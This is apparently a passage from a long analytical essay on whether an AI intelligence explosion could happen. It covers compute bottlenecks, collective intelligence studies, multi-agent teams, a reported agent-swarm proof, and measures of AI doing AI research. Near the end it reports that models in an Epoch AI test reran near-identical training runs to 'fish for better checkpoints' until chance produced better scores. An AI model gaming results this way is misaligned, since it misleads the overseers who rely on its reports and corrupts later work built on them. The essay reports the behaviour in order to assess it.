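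Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this with a model in which hardware stays fixed and only software improves. The crucial quantity is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power.

If *σ* is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough that a runaway requires the same condition as Ord's, that *λ* is larger than *β*. If *σ* is below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could produce one without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

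They estimated *σ* from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies respond by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power can replace researchers. When wages rose 1% relative to computing prices, computing power per employee rose about 2.6%. This gave an estimate for *σ* of 2.58, which makes a runaway possible.

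Their second estimate suggests the opposite. As models grow, an experiment has to be larger to show whether an idea works at full scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the best models, instead of measuring its raw computing power. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, but companies paid for them anyway. The estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

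The data are too limited to show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the most important variable is largely a guess. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The second model still seems closer to how AI research works, since a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one.

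A laboratory can get around the shortage if it can predict the results of large experiments from small ones. It could run a thousand times as many experiments if models a thousandth of the full size gave reliable predictions. In the mathematical model, a fixed advantage of this kind speeds up progress but does not change the condition for an explosion. To change that condition, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. The other solution is to build more chips, which removes the fixed limit on hardware but adds the much longer generation time of factories.

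### What would have to be measured

Generation time is the easiest of these quantities to measure, since companies know when they start and finish each model. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, with separate figures for initial training and for the later stage in which a model learns from automatically checked answers. How far generation time can still fall also matters, because a company that has cut a step from six months to three may find that the remaining time is mostly computation it cannot shorten.

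The exponents are harder to estimate. For *λ*, researchers would need to compare teams of different sizes working on similar problems. For *β*, they would need to measure how much more effort each further improvement of the same size takes. An error of 0.1 in either exponent can move *r* from one side of 1 to the other. For *σ*, companies would have to publish how many of their staff do research and how much computing power they use for research, separately from training and serving their products. Measuring how much AI research is already automated would show how close *L* is to growing along with *A*.

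Choosing a scale for *A* is also a problem because, as the chess example shows, growth can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. Ord points out that this does not affect the test for a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite when nothing remarkable has happened. For example, the average time between a system's errors on a kind of task becomes infinite when the system stops making them, even if the tasks are narrow. Ord has the same worry about the time horizons published by the evaluation group METR, which measure the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person.

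A rising growth rate is not enough evidence of a singularity either. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, it would increase about 310-fold in a year. That is faster than exponential growth, but a rate that rises by a fixed amount each month never leads to a singularity.

Even perfect measurements would cover only the levels AI has already reached, but Ord's conditions concern every level still to come. An *r* of 1.25 today could fall below 1 when the easy improvements run out, and an *r* of 0.75 could rise when machines take over a step people used to do. Measured values are therefore better evidence about the next few doublings than about where the process ends.

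## Whether many minds do better than one

Every collective account assumes that organisation adds intelligence that the members lack. Testing this requires a baseline for the group's performance. *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* uses two from research on teams. A group achieves weak synergy when it does better than its average member, and strong synergy when it does better than its best member. If three people score 50, 60 and 80 on a problem alone and 70 together, they have achieved only weak synergy and would have done better to submit the best member's answer.

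A collective account of the singularity needs strong synergy, because otherwise the best single mind would do just as well. With machines, the comparison should also hold resources equal. Ten AI agents that together use ten times the computing power of one may outperform it only because of the extra power.

### A general intelligence for groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether groups show the same pattern. If they do, a short test could provide the measure of collective IQ that Engelbart lacked, at least for small groups.

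In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources, then played checkers against a computer. Woolley and colleagues used factor analysis to look for hidden quantities that would make scores on different tasks rise and fall together. One factor, which they called *c*, explained 43% of the variation between groups, and the next explained only 18%. In tests of individual intelligence, the first factor typically explains 30% to 50%.

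A group's *c* score predicted its result at checkers with a correlation of 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for that of the most intelligent member, and neither was statistically significant. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members each, found a similar factor. Its final task was to design a building, and *c* predicted the result less well, with a correlation of 0.28.

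Groups had higher *c* scores when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when no one dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the emotion test. Motivation and satisfaction made no clear difference. Woolley and colleagues thought it would be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than a person's, and asked whether better electronic tools could do it.

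However, *c* compares groups with one another, so it is not evidence that a group outperforms its members. Even if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone, the analysis would still find a *c* factor if the same groups fell furthest short on every task. The result supports the narrower claim that how people work together makes a lasting difference to how well they do.

Even this narrower claim is disputed. In three 2017 studies of 312 people in Britain and India, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta concluded that individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. When they combined two of the studies in one statistical model, individual IQ explained all of the group factor. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect.

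The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) point out in *g versus c* that several of Bates and Gupta's group tasks, such as filling in missing letters, are known to measure individual intelligence well. One clever member can often supply the answer to a task like that, whereas a negotiation depends more on everyone involved.

Rowe and colleagues reviewed 19 samples with 1,359 groups. All the attempts by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the collective intelligence factor, *c*, succeeded, and all the independent attempts failed at least partly. In the pooled data, *c* still predicted performance on later tasks better than the members' average IQ did, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.06. But Woolley and her collaborators produced all but one of the studies behind the 0.26 figure, and in three earlier meta-analyses the correlation between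 average IQ and group performance was 0.28. About 80% of the studies were also too small to detect such effects reliably.

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports Woolley. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong evidence for a general factor. The best predictor was how the members collaborated, which was about twice as important as their individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). But Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it is not the independent replication that was called for.

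Both sides have since moved away from a single number for collective intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found two factors and no link with turn-taking, emotion reading or the share of women. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed 22 studies with the same totals as the 2021 paper and preferred a hierarchy that separates collective memory, attention and reasoning. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, people without a developmental condition often score near the maximum on the emotion-reading test, so it may not distinguish well between them.

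Testing for strong synergy requires a different kind of experiment. Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and colleagues ran one with 1,200 people, who solved the same type of problem at several levels of complexity, alone or in groups. Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one on complex problems, but not on simple ones, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Are Teams Better Than Individuals at Getting Work Done*. Efficiency here accounts for both the quality of a solution and the time spent on it. On quality alone, the groups beat all but the highest-scoring individuals.

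This is strong synergy in one respect, and it appears on the harder problems, where a collective account requires it. But a group uses several people's time, and the best individuals still found the best solutions. This last finding favours the individual account, because an intelligence explosion depends heavily on the best ideas.

### When a person stops helping the machine

Garry Kasparov gave Vinge's idea of human-computer chess teams its first prominent trial in June 1998, in a match against Veselin Topalov where both players could consult a program. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the programs had largely removed his advantage.

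In 2005, an online chess tournament let any combination of people and computers enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also used chess programs. Garry Kasparov attributed their win to how they directed the computers and compared the results. At that time, a well-organised team could beat both a better player and a better computer, much as Engelbart would have expected.

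The advantage did not last, because only the programs kept improving. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. If people still added much, the better players would regularly beat opponents who have the same programs. But chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and that would prevent even a brilliant human partner from winning. Under either explanation, the person no longer improves the result.

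Arithmetic shows why this can happen in other fields. Suppose a program answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person overrules it ten times and is right six times. The team then scores 92. If a later program gets 99 right, only one mistake is left to find. A person who still overrules it ten times will be wrong at least nine times, and the team will score at most 91. The person is as able as before, but now needs to be far better at judging when to overrule the program.

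Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found the same pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform both partners when the person was stronger alone, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. They also did worse on decisions than on creating content, where a person can revise a draft instead of choosing between two answers.

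These experiments used systems that are now well out of date. In a 2025 field experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 employees of Procter & Gamble real product-development problems. The employees worked alone or in pairs, with or without a language model. The researchers compared the quality of each arrangement with that of one person working without AI:

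| Arrangement | Improvement in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

Adding a second person improved the average proposal considerably when people worked without AI, but hardly at all when they used it. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth, so a second person may matter more for rare successes than for the average. The experiment did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the people were still the stronger partner.

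### A conversation inside one model

The experiments so far join separate minds. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for something like a group inside a single AI model. They studied reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Developers train them to do this by rewarding correct answers.

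Kim, Lai and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models for comparison, then used another AI system to label the written reasoning. After adjusting for length, the share of reasoning texts in which the model posed and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model. DeepSeek-R1 also changed perspective more often. In one chemistry problem, the labelling system identified five "voices", including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions. The researchers call this a "society of thought".

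A correlation like this could arise even if the conversational style did nothing, so they also ran a causal test. They used a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text.
2. They picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!", about two-thirds of the time in conversations.
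3. They artificially strengthened or weakened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle gave it a few numbers to combine into a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.
4. They compared the results with those from strengthening other features chosen at random.

Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also led to more questions, conflicting views and answer checks in the model's reasoning. The test therefore shows that a change inside the model can cause both more conversational reasoning and better answers.

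The experiment does not show that the conversation caused the better answers. Strengthening a random conversational feature beat strengthening a random non-conversational one by only about 4 percentage points, whereas strengthening the surprise feature added almost 28, so most of the gain seems to depend on something particular to that feature. Saying "Oh!" or "Wait" may simply make the model stop and look for mistakes, which doesn't require a debate. But in their statistical analysis, the researchers attribute only about a fifth of the effect to checking, backtracking and two similar habits, which leaves most of it unexplained.

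A training experiment gives more direct support. The researchers trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and conflicts between views became more common, although neither was rewarded. In a second test, they taught some models to imitate dialogues and others to imitate monologues, using the same problems and correct answers, before training them with rewards. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version of one model reached 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. For a second model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

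So a dialogue format can help a small model learn. But in the first model family, a version with no special preparation eventually caught up, which suggests that the format mainly sped up learning there. The tasks were also simple, and the models were tiny by 2026 standards.

Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning belongs to a simulated group or to one mind that simulates a group. Their result fits either description, because the "voices" share one network and one text, and each has access to everything the others have written. Vinge expected a superhuman mind to be organised internally as a society, but such a mind would still fit the individual account. The collective account needs evidence that dividing the work between separate minds is better than keeping it in one.

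### Teams of agents on an equal budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this division directly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, comparing single AI agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task. An agent here is a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as a web browser. They defined a single agent as one continuous line of reasoning, however much self-questioning it includes, so a society of thought counts as a single agent.

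In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without checking them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. All arrangements had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so larger teams had fewer steps per member.

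| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Work at a command line | not given | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
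| Repairing software | above 45% for most models | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory filings while another follows the news. The planning task is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and used much of its budget on messages between them.

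Kim, Gu and colleagues describe a trade-off behind these results. A single agent remembers everything it has done, while team members have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. A team does better when exploring several directions at once helps more than the lost information hurts. In 1998, More argued that a community could match a fast thinker by dividing up the work, but the planning results support the objection that some work cannot be divided.

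The gains also shrank as single agents got better. In the researchers' statistical model, teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Debate still helped a little on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, so the threshold is not strict. But the pattern suggests that teams will help less on any given task as models improve. Teams may keep their advantage if they are given harder tasks.

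The results have limits. For software repair and command-line work, each combination was tested on only 20 problems. The statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of new cases. The language models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old, and later ones may coordinate better.

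*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which teams of coding agents built web applications and coordination still added overhead. Each agent used the least text in teams of about eight, and in larger teams both the total and the amount per agent rose. Text use measures cost rather than quality, so a larger team could still be worth having if money is plentiful and time is short.

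### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

OpenAI used far more than eight agents in September 2026 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. The proof shows that it can, because under a smooth outside force the fluid's speed can grow without bound in a finite time.

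According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, all running on the same internal model. They found it 88 hours after the first agents were launched. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two such problems. It asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect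 each group's best ideas and pass them to the others.

This looks like a strong case for the collective account, because the agents divided the labour, tried competing approaches and exchanged ideas. But people made several of the important decisions, including which problem to concentrate on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The system was therefore a human-machine team, though people did not write the proof.

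It is also unclear how much the communication helped. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they evidently did most of their thinking separately. OpenAI has not reported how well 10,000 agents would have done without messages, or how well one agent would have done with the same total amount of computation. It also switched to a better version of the model during the work, which may explain some of the success.

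Using many agents certainly saved time. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens, and one a hundred times as fast would need about five months. With enough time or a fast enough machine, a single agent might get the same result, if it could keep track of so much work.

### Are copies one mind or many?

Whether the 10,000 agents count as one mind or many depends on the purpose of the count. They all had the same abilities and general knowledge, which suggests one mind doing many things at once. But each had its own working memory and learned what the others had found only through messages. By Vinge's bandwidth test they were many minds, because they exchanged far less information than the parts of a brain do.

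How much copies gain by judging a question together depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that 101 advisers each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

Real copies lie somewhere in between. When *n* estimates are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent estimates:

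*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 10,000 copies, the result is about 10 if *ρ* is 0.1, and still only about 99 if *ρ* is 0.01. A crowd of copies may therefore offer little more wisdom than a small committee of people who think differently. Nobody has published a value of *ρ* for OpenAI's agents, so these figures are only illustrations.

Searching for a proof is different, because only one attempt has to succeed and Lean can reject the bad ones. Shared mistakes do less harm as long as the copies try different approaches. OpenAI gave its agents different instructions to encourage this, and random choices in each agent's output also add variety. Without that variety, extra copies would mostly duplicate work, which is the loss that Ord's exponent *λ* measures. But adding copies will not produce a kind of idea that the model cannot generate at all.

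The agents worked as many minds when searching but may have been equivalent to only a few when judging. In some respects they resemble Good's ultraintelligent machine more than a society, because improving their one underlying model improves every agent at once, and no human group can improve all its members that way.

### Were earlier intelligence explosions social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make the broadest recent case for the collective account. They argue that the picture of a single mind improving itself until it is godlike is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". The argument has four steps:

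1. Each earlier intelligence explosion came from a new social unit rather than better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.
2. Language models continue this sequence, because they learn from the accumulated record of human communication.
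3. Reasoning models improve by developing societies of thought, and agents can now copy themselves, divide a task and recombine the results.
4. The next explosion will therefore come from billions of people and even more AI agents interacting, and will grow like a city rather than a single mind.

The first step holds for the past few thousand years but fails for the earlier period. Human brains have changed little in those few thousand years, so writing and institutions must explain much of what people have achieved in that time. But the brains of human ancestors had roughly tripled in size over about three million years. The British anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whom Evans and colleagues cite on primates, found that species living in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. If group life drove the change, it did so by producing better individual brains. The link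 with group size is also uncertain, since a 2017 study of more than 140 primate species by Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

Even if human progress had purely social causes, that would be weak evidence about AI. As Yudkowsky argued in his answer to More, people have never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas developers can redesign an AI model within months.

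The second step shows where the models' knowledge came from, but a model that learned from a society's writing is still one system.

The third step goes beyond the experimental evidence. Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks, but the causal test used one kind of arithmetic puzzle and a small model, and most of the gain came from a single feature. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on that study, so the essay is not an independent assessment of it. Evans and colleagues also call conflict between agents a resource. This fits the financial tasks in Kim, Gu and colleagues' experiments but not the planning tasks, where every kind of team did worse than one agent.

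The essay also says that the era of human-AI "centaurs" has begun, but it cites no experiment in which such teams beat AI alone. The history of chess and the 2024 meta-analysis suggest that a team's advantage over AI alone can disappear once the AI is good enough.

The conclusion does not follow, though part of it may still be true. OpenAI's result shows that large numbers of agents can be extremely useful, and companies will probably run them this way wherever the work can be divided easily. That makes a society of agents a likely way to use advanced AI. The essay's historical argument does not establish whether the main source of further progress is the society or the model inside each agent.

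### What result would count for each side?

A fair test would use hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and give each of these arrangements the same total computing power:

- one agent with a very long memory
- many copies that cannot communicate
- many copies that can communicate
- a communicating team of different models with similar ability

If communicating copies clearly outperformed both the single agent and the isolated copies, organisation would provide a benefit that more thinking or more attempts could not. To support the collective account of an explosion, this advantage would also have to hold or grow as models improve. If isolated copies did just as well as communicating ones, the benefit would come from repeated attempts. If the single agent caught up as models improved, as Kim, Gu and colleagues' results hint, that would favour the individual account.

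The fourth arrangement would show whether a society needs different kinds of minds. If a mixed team regularly solved problems that a team of copies could not, progress would depend on keeping many kinds of AI, and one company's 10,000 agents would be a poor substitute for a scientific community. If mixing made no difference, a company could build the society by copying its best model.

To test whether people help, OpenAI could repeat its search on another open problem without anyone choosing the direction, moving agents or sharing results between groups. If the agents then did worse, human judgement would still matter. If they did equally well or better, mathematical research would have reached the point that chess reached when human partners stopped improving computers' play.

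## Whether the improvement loop can close inside one system

AI agents that needed no human direction would still run on chips that other companies make, and their laboratory would still need money to buy those chips. The individual and collective accounts differ on how much this dependence matters. If one laboratory can keep improving its AI with little outside help, a single system could become superhuman while the world around it stays much the same. If every improvement draws on suppliers, customers and rival researchers, growth would appear across the whole economy.

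### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 1998 and again in late 2008, in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects these posts. "Foom" is slang for one AI suddenly getting far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson imagined the business plan of a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The company will sell very little and immediately use each improved tool to improve the others, until it is ready to take over the world. Hanson thought investors should be very sceptical. Tools help to improve other tools all the time, but bursts of this kind of improvement usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy. His real-life example was Engelbart, whose laboratory had tried something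 similar without outpacing the rest of the computer industry.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. Better software helped Engelbart's staff but didn't improve their brains, which did most of the thinking. An AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to design.

Yudkowsky's best argument was that a strong self-improvement loop is unlikely to settle into gentle growth. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each split causes slightly less than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor the average reached 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either stall or improve explosively, because steady growth would require the returns from self-improvement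 to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

The range that allows fairly steady growth is wider than this suggests. If the equation's exponent *r* is 1.1 and the first doubling takes two years, growth reaches infinity only after about 30 years. The world economy contains many feedback loops, yet it has grown at a fairly steady rate for long periods.

Hanson's best argument was that a mind's power comes mainly from a huge stock of detailed knowledge and skills, which he called content, and less from a clever overall design. He thought no single project could produce all that content, so AI projects that traded it would beat one that worked alone. Yudkowsky expected AIs to differ too much internally to trade content easily, and thought an AI with a better design could quickly learn what it needed.

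Language models give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The models get most of their knowledge from human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest. But much the same general design learns law, chemistry and programming, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Trading content between AI systems has also turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky expected, because developers can train one model on the output of another, however different their internal designs.

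### Can a mind learn about the world by working on itself?

The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, extended Hanson's side of the argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence always depends on a body and surroundings. A child who grows up without human company does not develop normal human abilities, and people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve anything extraordinary. He wrote that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. No person has ever designed a mind greater than their own, so he expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, at the pace civilisation advances.

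Chollet also pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, because its discoveries lead to better instruments and methods for further research. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he judged that the pace of important discoveries had stayed roughly constant. He blamed growing friction, such as the difficulty of coordinating more people and keeping up with more papers.

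The argument about surroundings is somewhat weaker now, because language models are trained on much of what civilisation has written down. Yudkowsky replied in 2017 that a mind can go far beyond the surroundings that shaped it, since humans built Moon rockets with brains that evolved for life on the savannah. The comparison with science is harder to answer, because science is a large improvement loop that has had diminishing returns, although the researchers in it never became better thinkers.

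Heylighen (2026) argues that a mind cannot, by working on itself, gain a much broader understanding of the world than its data contain. Now that AI has absorbed most human knowledge, he expects further training on the same material to add less and less. New knowledge requires contact with the world through people, robots, sensors and scientific instruments. More reasoning improves predictions about weather, markets and societies only a little, because the necessary information is often missing. Heylighen therefore expects a global brain of people and AI to grow, rather than one AI that improves alone.

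Heylighen is probably right about medicine or economics. An AI that became ten times better at reasoning overnight would still not know how patients respond to an untested drug. But a loop inside a laboratory mainly needs knowledge of how to train AI, and the laboratory's computers can produce that knowledge, because every training run is an experiment that gives data about training. Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly helps with coding and theorem proving, and that AI has begun to make its own software more efficient. His argument is therefore stronger as a reason to expect limits on what a self-improved AI would know about the world than as a reason the loop could not run.

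### Three loops, each wider than the last

How much the loop needs from outside depends on what the AI improves. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish three feedback loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | What it still needs from others | Time for one trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Chips, electricity and money | Weeks to months |
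| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | Factories and specialised suppliers | Months to years |
| Chip production | The number of chips, by building factories, power stations and robots | Land, raw materials and legal permission | Probably years at first |

A software intelligence explosion uses only the first loop. An AI-technology explosion uses the first two, and a full-stack explosion uses all three.

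If an AI finds a way to train equally good models with half the computing power, its laboratory can use the method the same day on chips it already owns. But if the AI designs a better chip, the laboratory needs a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands to print circuit patterns, and ASML buys parts from hundreds of other firms. To make far more chips, the AI would also need mines, power lines, and construction crews or robots to replace them, so the growing system would include a large part of an industrial economy.

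The software loop is the fastest and the only one that fits the individual account well. But it relies on a fixed stock of chips, and estimates differ on whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. The wider loops are slower but more likely to continue, since they expand the resources that would otherwise run short. Improvement could also begin in one laboratory and then spread. If software improvements ran out after a few years, further growth would depend on the chip industry and eventually on everything that supplies it.

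Today's loop already depends on customers outside the laboratory, who pay for much of the computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 he covered. More revenue buys more chips, which help to make better models and attract more customers. A laboratory that hid its best AI, as UberTool planned to do with its tools, would need another way to pay for computing power.

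### How much AI research can AI do?

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement and that people had devised every major recent advance in AI design. Measurements from the autumn of 2026 show that AI now does a substantial part of that work, but they show less clearly whether it could do all of it.

OpenAI measured how its own researchers use coding agents. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

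Researchers chose which tasks to give agents, so the rise in success rate from 23% to 46% may partly reflect a better sense of what agents can do. It could also understate the progress if researchers now give agents harder tasks of the same length. A closed loop needs long chains of tasks to succeed. An agent with a 46% success rate per task would complete five in a row about 2% of the time, compared with 77% for an agent with a 95% success rate. People now repair the failures, and without them an agent would have to notice its own mistakes and try again.

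OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, describes in more detail what people still do. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, but high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what they wrote. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown substantially.

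In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents can come up with a useful new idea and make it work. The group chose a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the method to invent something equally good, and gave each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after an adjustment because its version slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

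The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because Epoch chose a human method that was already known to work. Most human attempts to invent a training method fail too, and nobody gave human teams the same task and budget. One method is also a very small sample. But newer models whose training data probably included the method still did not match its full gain, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

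The models' dishonesty may matter more for a closed loop than their low scores. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Human reviewers caught this, but in a loop without them, the next model would build on improvements that do not exist, and errors could accumulate along with real gains.

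*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), released in December, describes a broader test of 45 research tasks, each with a working baseline and a theoretical best score. Agents had up to 12 hours on a high-end GPU for each task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between these scores. That could be good or poor by human standards, because the paper gives no human results and some of the best scores may be impossible to reach. The result for pre-training, the initial stage that takes months, is more informative. It was the weakest area, with no model closing more than 6.2% of the gap on average, so agents contribute least to the slowest part of the loop.

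*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR paper by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that models' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach a month of full-time work in about nine and a half months.

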